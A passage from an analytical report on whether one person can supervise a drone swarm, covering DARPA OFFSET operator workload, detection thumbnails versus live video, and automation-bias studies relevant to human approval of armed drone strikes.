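The busiest period was on 16 November, when important visitors watched the first 35 minutes of the shift. The team wanted to send out every working vehicle at once and keep as many as possible moving. Fifteen minutes before the start, the operator rated their stress at 7 out of 7. While the visitors were there, 70 of the 432 estimates (16.2%) were in the overload range, compared with 4.7% for the rest of the shift.

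Much of the early trouble came from vehicles blocking each other. Satellite positioning could be wrong by up to 5 metres, so the team spaced the vehicles 5 metres apart in the launch area, which DARPA had deliberately kept small. Vehicles still sometimes could not find a clear path past their neighbours. A blocked drone had to hover while it looked for another route, which used up its battery. If it stayed blocked, the operator could send a "nudge" command that made it climb before trying again.

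Operators usually waited for the vehicles to resolve problems on their own. When visitors were watching, the operator intervened earlier and issued more commands, and workload rose. Walker and colleagues use the term "neglect benevolence" for the idea that a swarm can do better if its operator leaves it alone for a while. That may be hard for an operator under pressure to show results or to stop something going wrong.

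The highest estimate of the exercise, 70.23, came at 10:07. The operator was trying to work out which vehicles were still blocked over the launch area, and whether the ones coming back had finished their tasks or run into a hazard. Both kinds of drone flew home by themselves, so the operator could not tell them apart by their movements alone. A similar problem caused the longest overload of that shift, which lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds. The operator was trying to find out how many vehicles were still active, how many were disabled and how many needed new batteries.

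Choosing individual vehicles was another cause. The dispatcher normally did this, but it didn't distinguish real vehicles from simulated ones, so in one shift the operator had to select only simulated drones by hand, knowing that a mistake could launch a real one near the safety crew. The operator told Adams and colleagues about feeling "red lined" when this kind of work went on without a break. An operator selecting vehicles one by one could not pay attention to anything else.

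The longest overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds, on 17 November, when hardly anything was flying. The vehicles communicated through a single mobile-phone base station, and the network kept failing. Each time the team restarted it, they also had to restart every vehicle and the dispatcher. During the overload, the operator was trying to give orders to 30 simulated vehicles while the system was still malfunctioning. This overload and the longest one from the day before account for about a quarter of all the overload in the data.

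A more dangerous failure came later in the same shift. At 13:31 the operator launched the mission plan with real drones in strong wind, but the display was not receiving their positions. Almost immediately, drones of one model began falling out of the sky. Colleagues asked the operator, the one person in charge of the swarm, to recall the rest of that model. The operator could not issue commands until the display was working again, and began trying to recall them at 13:37, about six minutes after the launch.

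Sometimes the display kept working but was out of date. The other operator recalled a period when the vehicles' reported positions were at least half a minute old, and the team went on giving orders anyway. "We were flying blind," the operator said. At an illustrative speed of 10 metres per second, a drone covers 300 metres in half a minute, about the width of the whole site. (What a drone should do by itself when it loses contact is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

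These episodes make the low average less reassuring. The operator had little to do when the plan worked. The peaks came when something went wrong and the operator had to find out what individual vehicles were doing, which is also when a supervisor is most likely to need to step in. An operator who is comfortable for 97% of the day could still be too busy to stop an armed drone that picks the wrong target during the other 3%.

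### The rest of the team

Besides the operator, Raytheon's team had safety spotters around the site, people to change the batteries, and someone who ran the dispatcher in another part of the building. A team leader gave the operator instructions, and another team member's job included choosing which tactics to issue. The researcher collecting the workload data also passed radio messages to and from the operator.

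Both operators said that talking to the colleagues who helped them added to their workload, especially when someone switched quickly between asking for information and asking for a new task. Shane Clark, who led Raytheon BBN's work on OFFSET, told Popular Science that there were too many vehicles in the air for the spotters to track, so they carried phones that vibrated when one came too close.

Northrop Grumman's team divided the work more formally. At FX-6 it had one person in each of four main roles. The swarm commander decided on the plan, and the swarm operator turned it into tactics by drawing on a map with a mouse. A health engineer handled faults and the network, while a field operations officer ran the launch area with eight or nine support staff. An engineer from the radio manufacturer also helped.

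Northrop Grumman's team reports that each role carried as much responsibility as one person could handle without being overloaded. This is an observation from several years of exercises, not a measurement, but it counts against the idea that one person can do everything. The team's health engineer would have handled several of the problems that overloaded Raytheon's operators, such as finding out why a vehicle had stopped responding.

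The team had 174 vehicles (84 in the air and 90 on the ground) for one operator, or about 14 for each of the 12 or 13 people in the core team and field crew. Short battery life and safety rules for prototypes created much of the fieldwork, and the team expects to need fewer people as the technology improves. The commander and the health engineer would be harder to do without.

The two teams also differed in how they handled communication. Northrop Grumman's vehicles relayed messages to one another, so they could stay in contact even when a building blocked the direct signal to the base. Their operator could also use a separate emergency radio channel to order every drone to land and switch off its motors. This helps if the main network fails, but it cannot stop one drone and leave the others flying.

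Northrop Grumman's team did not measure its operator's workload, and it took part mainly in the first phase of the mission, scouting. The later phases required entering buildings, and the team's ground robots could not position themselves accurately enough to do that. Its use of 174 vehicles therefore shows that one operator, with a good deal of help, can send out a very large swarm to scout.

On 18 November, Raytheon's team tried splitting the job between two operators. Each took half of the team's area and warned the other before giving orders near the boundary. This was the shift with 140 real and 50 simulated vehicles, of which the pair deployed 110.

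The operator whose workload was measured was never overloaded and said that sharing had made the job easier. The other operator, who was responsible for the mission plan, reported a higher workload than usual and sometimes could not tell whose orders had caused an event near the boundary. Network failures also left the measured operator with little to do for parts of the shift. The result is therefore weak evidence that two operators can comfortably run a swarm of that size.

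### Whether the results justify a "Yes"

Adams and colleagues answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, whether one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots. They give good reasons for testing it with a trained operator. A swarm this complicated needs one, and letting a beginner launch dozens of drones near people would have been unsafe. Military operators would also be trained, so in that respect the developers may be a better guide than students who have just learned a simulator.

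The conditions were also far more realistic than in a laboratory. Adams and colleagues argue that no laboratory could reproduce them, and their data are the first of their kind. The team worked on site for an average of 13.5 hours a day, seven days a week, in cold weather and high winds, with equipment that kept breaking. A more mature system might well have caused fewer peaks.

Using developers also had drawbacks. On 17 November, the operator repaired a fault in the display during the shift, and later changed a communication setting to get the vehicles' positions back. A soldier with ordinary training might not have known how to do either.

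Two people are also too few to show how much operators vary. One averaged an estimated workload of 49.6 in the field and had 263 of the 377 overload estimates, while the other averaged 43.0. The first operator also had the two hardest shifts, so the data cannot show how much of the difference was due to the person.

The workload estimates could be too high or too low. For visual workload, they used a fixed average from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. That value stayed the same whether the operator was searching a crowded display or waiting for the network to restart, so the estimates could easily have missed overload caused mainly by looking at too much.

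Speech data were missing from several shifts, and the noise meter kept failing. In the five shifts where it worked at all, only about 22% of its readings were good. The researchers filled the gaps with random values based on those readings.

On the other hand, stress seems to have pushed some workload estimates too high, and the algorithm sometimes estimated heavy physical work when the operator was hardly moving. The operators' own ratings averaged 33 out of 100, compared with about 47 for the algorithm. But on 17 November, a distraction prevented the rating that should have coincided with a peak. The true share of time in overload could be higher or lower than 3.1%.

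Mission success is harder to judge than workload. Adams and colleagues say the operators completed their missions but give no score for any of them. On the visitors' day, the main goal was to keep many vehicles moving. Walker and colleagues more modestly call accomplishing "even parts of the scenario" progress, and report that the swarm surveyed every building in play and identified various threats.

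Nobody scored the operators' judgement of targets, which is the most important gap for armed drones. Operators had little to judge because software read the tags. In Northrop Grumman's account, many tags had one pattern inside another. A vehicle could read the outer pattern from farther away, but that pattern typically gave only a general category, such as "person". The vehicle had to get closer to read the inner pattern, which showed whether the person was hostile. This resembles the real problem of identifying someone at a distance.

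The operators had little means of checking the software. Raytheon's team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles were often out of contact. According to Clark, by FX-6 the vehicles sent back only notifications of what they had found, never raw pictures. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that software that has to recognise real objects would make more mistakes, and that dealing with them could add an unknown amount to the operator's workload.

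Data from Northrop Grumman's swarm suggest how large that increase could be. In one run, 100 vehicles detected about 600 tags in the first 20 minutes, or one every two seconds. Many tags were building labels or other harmless markers, and nobody had to check each one. But if one in ten had needed a 20-second look from a person, the checks would have taken all 20 minutes.

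## Confirming a target from a still image instead of live video

OFFSET's vehicles sent their operators labels without pictures, so the operators had no way to check the labels. Live video would let them check, but it takes up a lot of radio capacity and somebody has to watch it. A detection thumbnail is a compromise in which the drone sends one picture when its software finds something, and the operator judges from that picture whether the software is right.

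### From camera frame to alert

The detection software labels an object, draws a box around it in the camera frame, and gives the label a confidence score. A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% chance that the label is right only if the developers have checked the scores against real results.

A truck may stay in view for hundreds of frames, so the software has to combine its detections into a single report. *UAVs Beneath the Surface* (2022) describes drones in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in which robots searched tunnels and caves for objects such as backpacks, drills and mannequins representing survivors. Those drones reported an object only after detecting it four times. The software then picks one frame, crops it around the object and compresses it, which discards fine detail.

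The message also carries the label, the score, the time and an estimated position, which the software calculates from the drone's position and the camera's direction. For five objects that the drones found in the competition's final, the estimates were off by 1.3 to 3.1 metres. Those estimates were accurate enough to score points, but a three-metre error could direct a strike at the wrong truck if two were parked side by side.

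The size of the crop determines how much of the surroundings the operator sees. *Adapting astronomical source detection software to help detect animals in thermal images* (2017) describes a project to find people and cows in thermal images from drones. The software cut out squares twice as wide as the objects and passed them to another program for sorting. By that rule, a truck seven metres long would get a square 14 metres across. A person judging a strike would need to see much more.

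Designers can therefore add a picture of the wider scene, attach a few seconds of video or let the operator call up live video from the drone. *CERBERUS* (2022) describes an interface from the underground competition that offered several of these options. It showed each detection as a camera image with a box and a label, and let the supervisor pause and rewind the robots' video.

A drone can also rescan an area before taking much of the operator's time. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes a system with two confidence thresholds. A detection above the higher threshold waits for the operator's decision. If a detection passes only the lower one, the drone scans the area further and meanwhile sends an alert that expires if the operator has no time for it. The drone drops the detection if the extra scan doesn't raise the confidence enough. The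 operator sets both thresholds and must accept either more false alarms or more missed objects.

### How much radio capacity thumbnails save

The operator with forty drones received four alerts a minute. Suppose each thumbnail is 30 kilobytes and live video from one drone needs 2 megabits per second (2,000 kbit/s). The other sizes in this table are also invented.

| What the drones send | Size per alert | Average capacity needed |
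|---|---|---|
| A crop | 30 kB | 16 kbit/s |
| A crop and a picture of the wider scene | 180 kB | 96 kbit/s |
| A crop and a five-second clip | 1,280 kB | 683 kbit/s |
| Live video from one drone, on request | – | 2,000 kbit/s |
| Live video from all forty drones | – | 80,000 kbit/s |

Thumbnails need, on average, one five-thousandth of the capacity of forty video feeds, but a link sized for that average, 16 kbit/s, would be too slow. Each thumbnail would take 15 seconds to arrive. If five drones spotted the same convoy at once, the last picture would arrive after 75 seconds. A five-second video clip would take more than ten minutes.

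Other traffic can also delay the pictures. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) reports that in field tests of underground robots, large messages such as maps and images blocked detection reports when the link was weak. After a redesign, the share of object images that the robots delivered rose from 30% to 100%.

Low-quality video at a low frame rate is a middle option between a still image and full live video. *Heterogeneous Ground-Air Autonomous Vehicle Networking in Austere Environments* (2022) describes how Team MARBLE, which came third in the underground final, sent its supervisor one frame a second from its ground robots, at a JPEG quality of 10 out of 100. This came to 51.6 megabytes over an hour, or an average of about 115 kbit/s for all four robots. The pictures were grainy, but the supervisor used them to steer a robot through fog and to find objects that the software had missed. At the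 same rate, forty robots would need about 1.1 Mbit/s.

*NimbRo Rescue* (2018) describes a disaster-response robot that sent even less over its slowest link: one 160 × 120 pixel image per second. Its operators could make quick decisions without waiting for better pictures, which arrived in bursts. Neither team ran a controlled comparison of frame rates or compression levels. Steering a robot around an obstacle also takes less detail than telling a soldier from a farmer.

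### Thumbnails in maritime search

Coastguards and navies already use thumbnails to search the sea. ViDAR, a system from Sentient Vision, scans the water with one or more 9-megapixel cameras, according to sUAS News' *Sentient ViDAR demonstrates real time search and detect* (2015). Tech Briefs' *ViDAR optical radar provides new maritime search capability* reports that the system clips a small picture from the video for each detection and sends only that picture and its coordinates. The operator uses the pictures to choose which detections to inspect, and the aircraft's main camera zooms in on those while ViDAR keeps searching.

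Sentient Vision, the maker of ViDAR, says the system lets a small drone search up to 80 times more ocean per flight (*ViDAR optical radar turns tactical UAS in to wide area search tool*, 2018). Unmanned Systems Technology's *Using ViDAR for Surveillance at Sea* gives a detection rate of more than 96% for objects as small as a human head in the water. Both figures are promotional. Sentient Vision also reports that, in a trial on a ScanEagle drone, the system detected a fast boat at 9.1 nautical miles and a submerged whale at 1.5 nautical miles, the kind of detection that someone then has to identify.

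ViDAR's operators use the thumbnail to decide where to point a better camera, and can then identify the object from the zoomed view. A cheap attack drone may have no better camera, so the operator has to approve the strike from the thumbnail. The sea is also easier to search than a town because most of it is empty.

### Stills compared with video

One clear advantage of a still over video is that it stays on the screen. Plantz and colleagues' participants often missed targets that crossed the video quickly. Skirlo, Matthews and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of relative effectiveness of video with serial visual presentation*, showed people forest scenes either as video or as a series of stills. Each still stayed up until the next replaced it, so both versions covered the ground at the same speed.

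People found a larger share of the military targets in the stills than in the video. An earlier experiment by Mardell and colleagues had the same result when the targets were people lost in a forest. Skirlo and colleagues note that a patch of ground typically takes five seconds to cross the camera's view, so the 150 frames of video shot in that time hold almost the same information as one still. This is true only if the target isn't moving.

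Lewis, Wang and colleagues, in *Asynchronous Displays for multi-UV Search Tasks*, review five experiments that compared live video with stored pictures for one person operating several simulated robots. In the first two, ground robots stopped and panned their cameras to make panoramas, which participants could open later from a map. In the next two, software saved every frame from 12 ground robots and queued the frames that showed the most new ground. In the last, software laid pictures from drones over a three-dimensional model of the terrain.

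| Experiment | Robots | Targets found with video | Targets found with stills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panoramas, first test | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Panoramas, second test | 4 | 4.80 | 5.36 |
| | 8 | 7.07 | 5.50 |
| | 12 | 4.73 | 4.71 |
| Image queue, first test | 12 | 9.10 | 8.51 |
| Image queue, second test | 12 | 9.03 | 8.73 |
| Drones over terrain | 11 | 5.50 | 5.67 |

Overall, people found about as many targets with stills as with video, even though they saw far fewer pictures. In the first image-queue test, they also marked fewer false targets with stills. With the drones, they placed their marks more accurately with stills.

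Lewis and colleagues also report that people with the image queue missed fewer of the victims who appeared on camera, 7.5 instead of 9.3 in the first test and 7.2 instead of 8.7 in the second. These counts overstate the advantage, because the robots seem to have passed fewer victims in the sessions with stills. Victims found and missed add up to about 16 with stills and 18 with video. Of the victims who appeared on camera, people found 53% with stills and 49% with video in the first test, and 55% and 51% in the second.

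These are probably the closest tests of thumbnails with a large team of robots, but the stills were whole frames. In the first image-queue test, the software chose them to cover the ground and didn't try to recognise victims. The targets also stayed where they were. No published experiment seems to have tested whether one operator can reliably confirm a swarm's targets from detection thumbnails alone.

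The best argument for still images is that nobody can carefully watch forty videos at once. The operator would glance from one feed to the next and miss most of what appeared, whereas a queue of stills lets them spend as long as they need on each picture, at least until the queue grows too long.

### Pixels on the target

How much a person can tell from a picture depends heavily on how many pixels the object covers. The classic rule comes from John Johnson, who tested observers at a US Army laboratory in the 1950s. He measured detail by how many pairs of black and white lines an observer could make out across the object's smaller dimension. For a 50% chance of success, the observer needed about one pair to detect an object, four to recognise its type, such as a tank or a truck, and 6.4 to identify the model. Each pair takes up at least two pixels, so the three tasks need roughly 2, 8 and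 13 pixels across that dimension.

Those are minimums for clear pictures, and an observer with only 13 pixels still fails half the time. Johnson's "identification" also falls short of what a strike requires. An operator can identify a vehicle as a particular model of truck, but armies, aid agencies and farmers may all drive that model.

An object covers fewer pixels the farther away it is. *Structured Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2018) calculates, in a planning example, that the best of three cameras would have a 95% chance of detecting a person or a small boat from 889 metres up. By Johnson's ratio, the same camera would have to come within about 140 metres to have the same chance of identifying it. A drone that sends a picture as soon as it detects something therefore sends one of the least detailed pictures it will get.

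*Demonstrating Performance Benefits of Human-Swarm Teaming* (2023) describes a simulated search for casualties in which the image of each possible casualty sharpened as the drone approached. The user could classify the image early to save the drone the rest of the trip, though in a rescue an early mistake might leave someone behind. An operator confirming a target for attack has a strong reason to wait for a sharper image, but if the drone is already flying at the target, waiting uses up the time left to veto the strike.

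### Taking a second look

An operator who can't tell what a thumbnail shows might ask for another look, but this helps only if the second look provides new information.

Bertuccelli and Cummings, in *Operator Choice Modeling for Collaborative UAV Visual Search Tasks*, had 36 people supervise six simulated drones and search satellite and aerial pictures for objects such as a fighter jet or a helicopter pad. Every picture contained a target. In one version, people had to answer before moving on. In another, they could put a picture back in the queue for later, and a message suggested this after 25 seconds. In the third, the software put the picture back automatically after 25 seconds.

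People located the target correctly 73% of the time when they had to answer on the first look, 80% when they could put a picture off until later, and 78% when the software put pictures off for them. But the error rate rose with each look, from 22.7% on the first to 41.5% on the second and 63.2% on the third. People saw the same picture each time, and Bertuccelli and Cummings suspect that they felt pressure to give some answer when it came back.

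Part of the rise must also come from the choice of pictures, because people mostly put off the hard ones. The benefit therefore seems to have come from skipping those pictures altogether. People who could skip pictures found slightly fewer of all the possible targets, 51% to 53% instead of 54%, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Skipping an unclear thumbnail prevents a strike under management by consent, but not under management by exception.

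US Air Force researchers tried sending a drone back for a better view. In their simulation, an operator watched video from four drones and had to read the letter on the side of a white van, which was Y for a target or V for a harmless van. One member of the research team judged 2,395 first views and was right 74% of the time, but she called 35% of the harmless vans targets. This false alarm rate ranged from 3% to 70% depending on the viewing conditions, and picture resolution made the most difference.

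The software used these results to predict when she was likely to be wrong. It then sent a drone past the van again at a better height and angle. The second pass cut her false alarms to about an eighth of what they had been, and her misses by a third. Two other members of the team also improved when they used the software, even though it still based its predictions on her errors.

*Optimal Human–Machine Teaming for a Sequential Inspection Operation* describes the same approach, in which software works out whether a revisit is worthwhile and the best height and angle for it. A test in which three insiders read letters on vans is weak evidence about combat, but the size of the improvement is plausible because the second view contained information that the first did not. The drawback is that the drone can't search elsewhere while it flies back for a second look.

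The operator's doubts may be a useful guide to which pictures the drones should retake. The first team member was nearly always right when she felt at least moderately confident, but she felt that confident only about 15% of the time. Requiring that much confidence would have sent the drones back for most of the vans.

### What a single picture leaves out

Even a sharp still doesn't show movement. An operator can see a truck on a road but not whether it is driving towards friendly troops or away from them. A man kneeling at the roadside could be burying a bomb or changing a tyre, and a few seconds of video might show which.

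A tight crop also removes the surroundings. An operator who sees only a 14-metre square around a truck would miss children playing 20 metres away, although an explosion might reach them. The picture should cover at least the area in which the weapon could hurt people. A wider picture uses little radio capacity in the earlier example, but it gives the operator more to look at, so each alert takes longer.

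The laws of war forbid attacking people who are clearly surrendering. A still image may show raised hands if it has enough pixels, but it would miss a fighter dropping a rifle and walking forward just after the drone takes the picture. None of the experiments described here included anyone surrendering or asked participants to check for civilians near a target.

Every thumbnail is also out of date by the time the operator sees it. Robinson, Williams and colleagues measured this delay in 12 half-hour missions modelled on the underground competition (*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, 2022). Two expert operators worked with three or four robots and reviewed every detection before reporting it. When they only had to review detections, they looked at the picture an average of 68 seconds after the robot's first detection. When they could also direct the robots, the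 average delay was 103 seconds.

They then took another 31 seconds on average to report an object when they only reviewed detections, and 101 seconds when they could also direct the robots. Nobody had asked them to minimise these times, and the objects couldn't move. But a person walking covers about 95 metres in 68 seconds. A thumbnail should therefore show its age, and an operator with an old one needs a new picture before approving a strike.

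### What the detector never sends

An operator who sees only thumbnails can reject the detector's false alarms but can't find objects it missed. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) gives figures for both false alarms and missed objects from Team MARBLE's hour-long run in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge final, where one supervisor worked with four ground robots.

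The robots' cameras sent the supervisor 21 reports. Ten were false alarms and five were repeats of objects the team had already scored, so the supervisor approved only six. The team scored another five visible objects that the detector had failed to report. The supervisor spotted four of them in the grainy live video and one while looking through stored pictures near the end. Without the video and stored pictures, the team would have missed five of its 11 visual finds. Even with only four robots to supervise, the supervisor overlooked information about three more objects because of the workload.

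Similarly, according to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022), the winning team's supervisor could accept, reject or relabel a report, but found one of the scored objects by watching the image streams.

The drones in *UAVs Beneath the Surface* sent only one image with each report. When the software labelled a drill as a backpack, the operator saw the mistake in the image and reported a drill. The software also labelled a mannequin as a cube. It had detected the mannequin in 60 frames, but it merged these detections with many false ones and sent an image that did not show the mannequin, so the operator could not correct the label. Another mannequin appeared in three blurred frames with only part of a sleeve showing, and the software never detected it.

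Lowering the detection threshold would catch more objects but also produce more false alarms. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), a simulation of up to five drones looking for incidents such as fires and oil spills, returned a median of 37 pictures per mission. Typically, 95% of the pictures showed the incident in the oil spill missions, but only 57% did in the wildfire missions. At that rate, a wildfire mission with 37 pictures would include about 16 false alarms. In six missions, a drone flew over the incident and the software reported nothing. Nobody played the operator, so the simulation doesn't show how well a person would cope with the pictures.

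When a detector overlooks a target, an armed drone may fail to attack it. Overlooking a civilian is worse, because the operator may approve a strike believing that nobody else is there. The drones could send some whole frames that the detector had not flagged, much as the image queue did. If each of the forty drones sent one 150-kilobyte frame a minute, they would use 800 kbit/s in total, only 1% of the capacity that live video needs. But the operator, who already gets four alerts a minute and has time for only three, would have forty more pictures a minute to look at.

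## Whether the operator judges or merely agrees

A detection thumbnail arrives with a label, so the operator knows the software's answer before studying the picture. The label can change what the operator concludes, even if the picture is sharp enough to show that the label is wrong.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. It can lead an operator to act on bad advice, such as by approving a strike on an ambulance that the software has labeled "military truck". This is called an error of commission. An error of omission is a failure to act because the machine gave no warning, as when an operator overlooks a civilian because the software drew no box around them.

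### How a machine's answer changes a person's

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments that simulated drone strikes. In each trial, participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its answer, and participants could change theirs before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot's answers were random and contradicted participants half the time, whether they were right or wrong.

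| Measure | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Correct before the robot answered | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot contradicted them | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot contradicted them | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants' first answers were usually right, so most of the robot's contradictions were wrong, and following them tended to make the answers worse. The researchers had reminded everyone that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had introduced itself as fallible. A humanlike appearance made little difference. Online participants still changed their answers 65% of the time when a machine contradicted them using only a text box.

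Participants were also influenced when the robot agreed with them. Their confidence rose by about 16 points out of 100, even though the robot's answers were random and so were no evidence that the participants were right. An operator could likewise mistake a label that matches their own judgment for a second opinion.

Holbrook and colleagues' participants were civilians trying to remember a symbol that had disappeared, so they couldn't check who was right, whereas an operator with a thumbnail can look again. But the participants had made up their own minds before they heard from the robot, while an operator sees the thumbnail's label from the start. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, participants had to pick out a terrorist from a group of people. Almost nobody chose person C without help, but 35% did after learning that an AI had named C.

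In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a task in which they could check the advice they received. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, which could be right or wrong, from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. After AI advice, people who had got every practice question wrong changed their answer more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had got every one right. The operators most likely to accept a label are therefore probably those who are unsure what a blurred thumbnail shows.

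### Hours with little to do

Supervising drones can be dull, and bored people stop paying attention. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013), participants supervised simulated vehicles for four hours, with something to do only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. According to MIT News, they supervised four drones, used a colour code to label targets as hostile or friendly, and ordered the drones to fire on the hostile ones.

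Participants were distracted almost half the time. The best performer paid the most attention, but the runner-up scored only 1% lower despite being distracted for almost a third of the session. Four of the top five were distracted for more than a third of the session. They seem to have done well by switching their attention back to the drones often enough.

That strategy works when the system prompts the operator to help. It would work less well for wrong labels, because nothing marks them as wrong, and a colour code leaves little room for misidentification. *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Cummings, 2013), which reports a later experiment, found that extra alerts could help people who were distracted for long periods but might not suit those who could stay attentive on their own.

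Wohleber, Matthews and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, tested a task closer to approving strikes. For two hours, 131 students supervised four simulated drones. About every two minutes, they saw a still image of two to seven tanks, in which software had marked the ones it identified as enemies. Friendly tanks differed from enemy tanks only slightly in dimensions and gun length. The students had 20 seconds to authorise or refuse the strike. The software's recommendation was correct 86.7% of the time for half the students and 60% for the others.

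With the less reliable software, students' accuracy held up for the first 45 minutes, fell over the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes, when they could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes. With the more reliable software, accuracy dipped less, between 60 and 90 minutes. An eight-minute trial would have ended before either decline began.

Students in the study by Wohleber and colleagues agreed with the software less often as time went on, although the researchers had expected tired students to agree more often to save effort. The researchers suggest that the students began to ignore the software's advice because they came to see evaluating it as one more task. Fatigue therefore does not always make people approve whatever the software recommends, but it can still make their decisions worse.

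### Why better software can get weaker checks

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets are rare, people can still tell them from other objects about as well, but need more evidence before reporting one. This shift was no smaller in radiologists and airport security officers than in novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so publication bias may have inflated the average, but the shift appears in nearly every study.

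For someone checking a detector, the rare "target" is a wrong label. Better software makes wrong labels rarer, so the operator may need stronger evidence to reject one. Immediate feedback could make this worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. An operator who repeatedly sees approved strikes confirmed as correct might become more reluctant to refuse the next.

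As an illustration, this table applies Wolfe and colleagues' miss rates to an operator checking 1,000 labels, although finding an object in a picture is a different task from judging a label.

| Labels that are wrong | Wrong labels | Share the operator misses | Stopped | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 7% | 465 | 35 |
| 10% | 100 | 16% | 84 | 16 |
| 1% | 10 | 30% | 7 | 3 |

The operator's checking gets worse as the software improves, but the number of wrong approvals still falls, so better detectors are worth having. However, a force may use the improvement to justify many more strikes while assuming that the operator is as good a safeguard as before. If the best detector in the table produced 10,000 detections instead of 1,000, the operator would approve 30 wrong ones, almost twice as many as with the middling detector at 1,000 detections. The remaining errors would probably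 also be harder to spot, since better software would first eliminate the obvious ones.

Trust in the automation adds to the problem. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes an "automation conundrum", in which more reliable automation makes a supervisor less likely to notice critical information and be able to step in. Making the software less reliable would not solve this. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people in one experiment caught more of the automation's failures when it was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the work by hand.

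Rogers, Khasawneh and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Reliance and Trust in Decision Aids for UAV Target Identification*, used an eye tracker to measure how much people searched for themselves. Thirty students looked for red dots in 20-minute missions with two and four simulated drones. Software pointed out 90% of the targets for some students and 50% for others. The researchers told the first group that the drones had new sensors, and the second that the sensors were old or worn out.

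With four drones, students with the better software trusted it more and spent less time looking at the drones' pictures. They also did better at tagging targets, so relying on the software was sensible overall. But these early results come from an unfinished study, lack effect sizes, and don't show how many targets the students found that the software had missed. This matters because an operator could have a better total score while becoming less useful as a check on the software.

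### Three wrong strikes out of 96

Suppose software sends an operator 100 detections and five are wrong. The operator approves 98% of the 95 correct detections, or about 93, and catches 40% of the wrong ones, or two. That leaves about 96 strikes, of which three hit the wrong target.

The operator has reduced the wrong strikes from five to three, but common measures of performance would hardly show this benefit. The operator approves or refuses correctly 95.1% of the time, compared with 95% for someone who approved everything without looking. To tell the two apart, an evaluator needs the catch rate, which is the share of wrong detections that the operator refuses.

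The catch rate needed depends on how many wrong strikes are tolerable:

required catch rate = 1 − (wrong strikes tolerated / wrong detections)

If commanders will tolerate one wrong strike per 100 detections, the operator in the example has to catch 80% of the software's errors. If they will tolerate only one per 1,000, the operator has to catch 98%. If the software made one error per 100 detections, catching 90% would meet the second standard, but the operator might find the rarer errors harder to catch.

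No single catch rate separates supervision from mere agreement. But an operator who catches 40% of the software's mistakes lets most of them end in a strike, and anyone told that "a person approves every strike" would reasonably expect better. A sensible minimum is that the operator stops most of the errors and does about as well with the software's label as without it. If an operator who catches 40% of the wrong targets with the label would catch 80% without it, the label has halved their value as a check.

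Measuring the catch rate takes a lot of data. An evaluator needs roughly 60 wrong detections to estimate a rate of about 80% to within ten percentage points. If five in every 100 detections are wrong, that requires about 1,200 detections, and someone has to find out whether each one was correct.

### Evidence from military cadets

Students and members of the public may check automated advice less carefully than soldiers do. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found less automation bias in experiments where experts did tasks that matched their real work. Four of these studies found no automation bias, and others found much weaker evidence of it. Many of the studies that found it recruited online workers, who had little reason to check the advice.

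Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the aircraft experiment with 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. For trials where the advice was wrong, the researchers estimated, using a statistical model, that the rates were about 8% and 18%.

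That result is encouraging, but the cadets' figure comes from only 20 cases. The true rate of giving in to wrong advice is higher than 8%, because some cadets had already chosen the same wrong answer and had no correct answer to abandon. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure appears to include people who were already right and had nothing to change, so it is a poor measure of distrust of AI.

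Cadets may differ from the public because of their training, but they also knew more about AI and did better in practice, with 77% correct compared with 52%. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference. The experiment also measured only errors of commission, and nobody had to stay alert for hours.

*Robots in the moral loop* (2025) is a field study of US military cadets who received ethical advice from either a robot or a person. None of the cadets advised by the robot mentioned following it blindly. But self-reports are weak evidence here, since someone influenced by a machine may sincerely believe that they decided for themselves.

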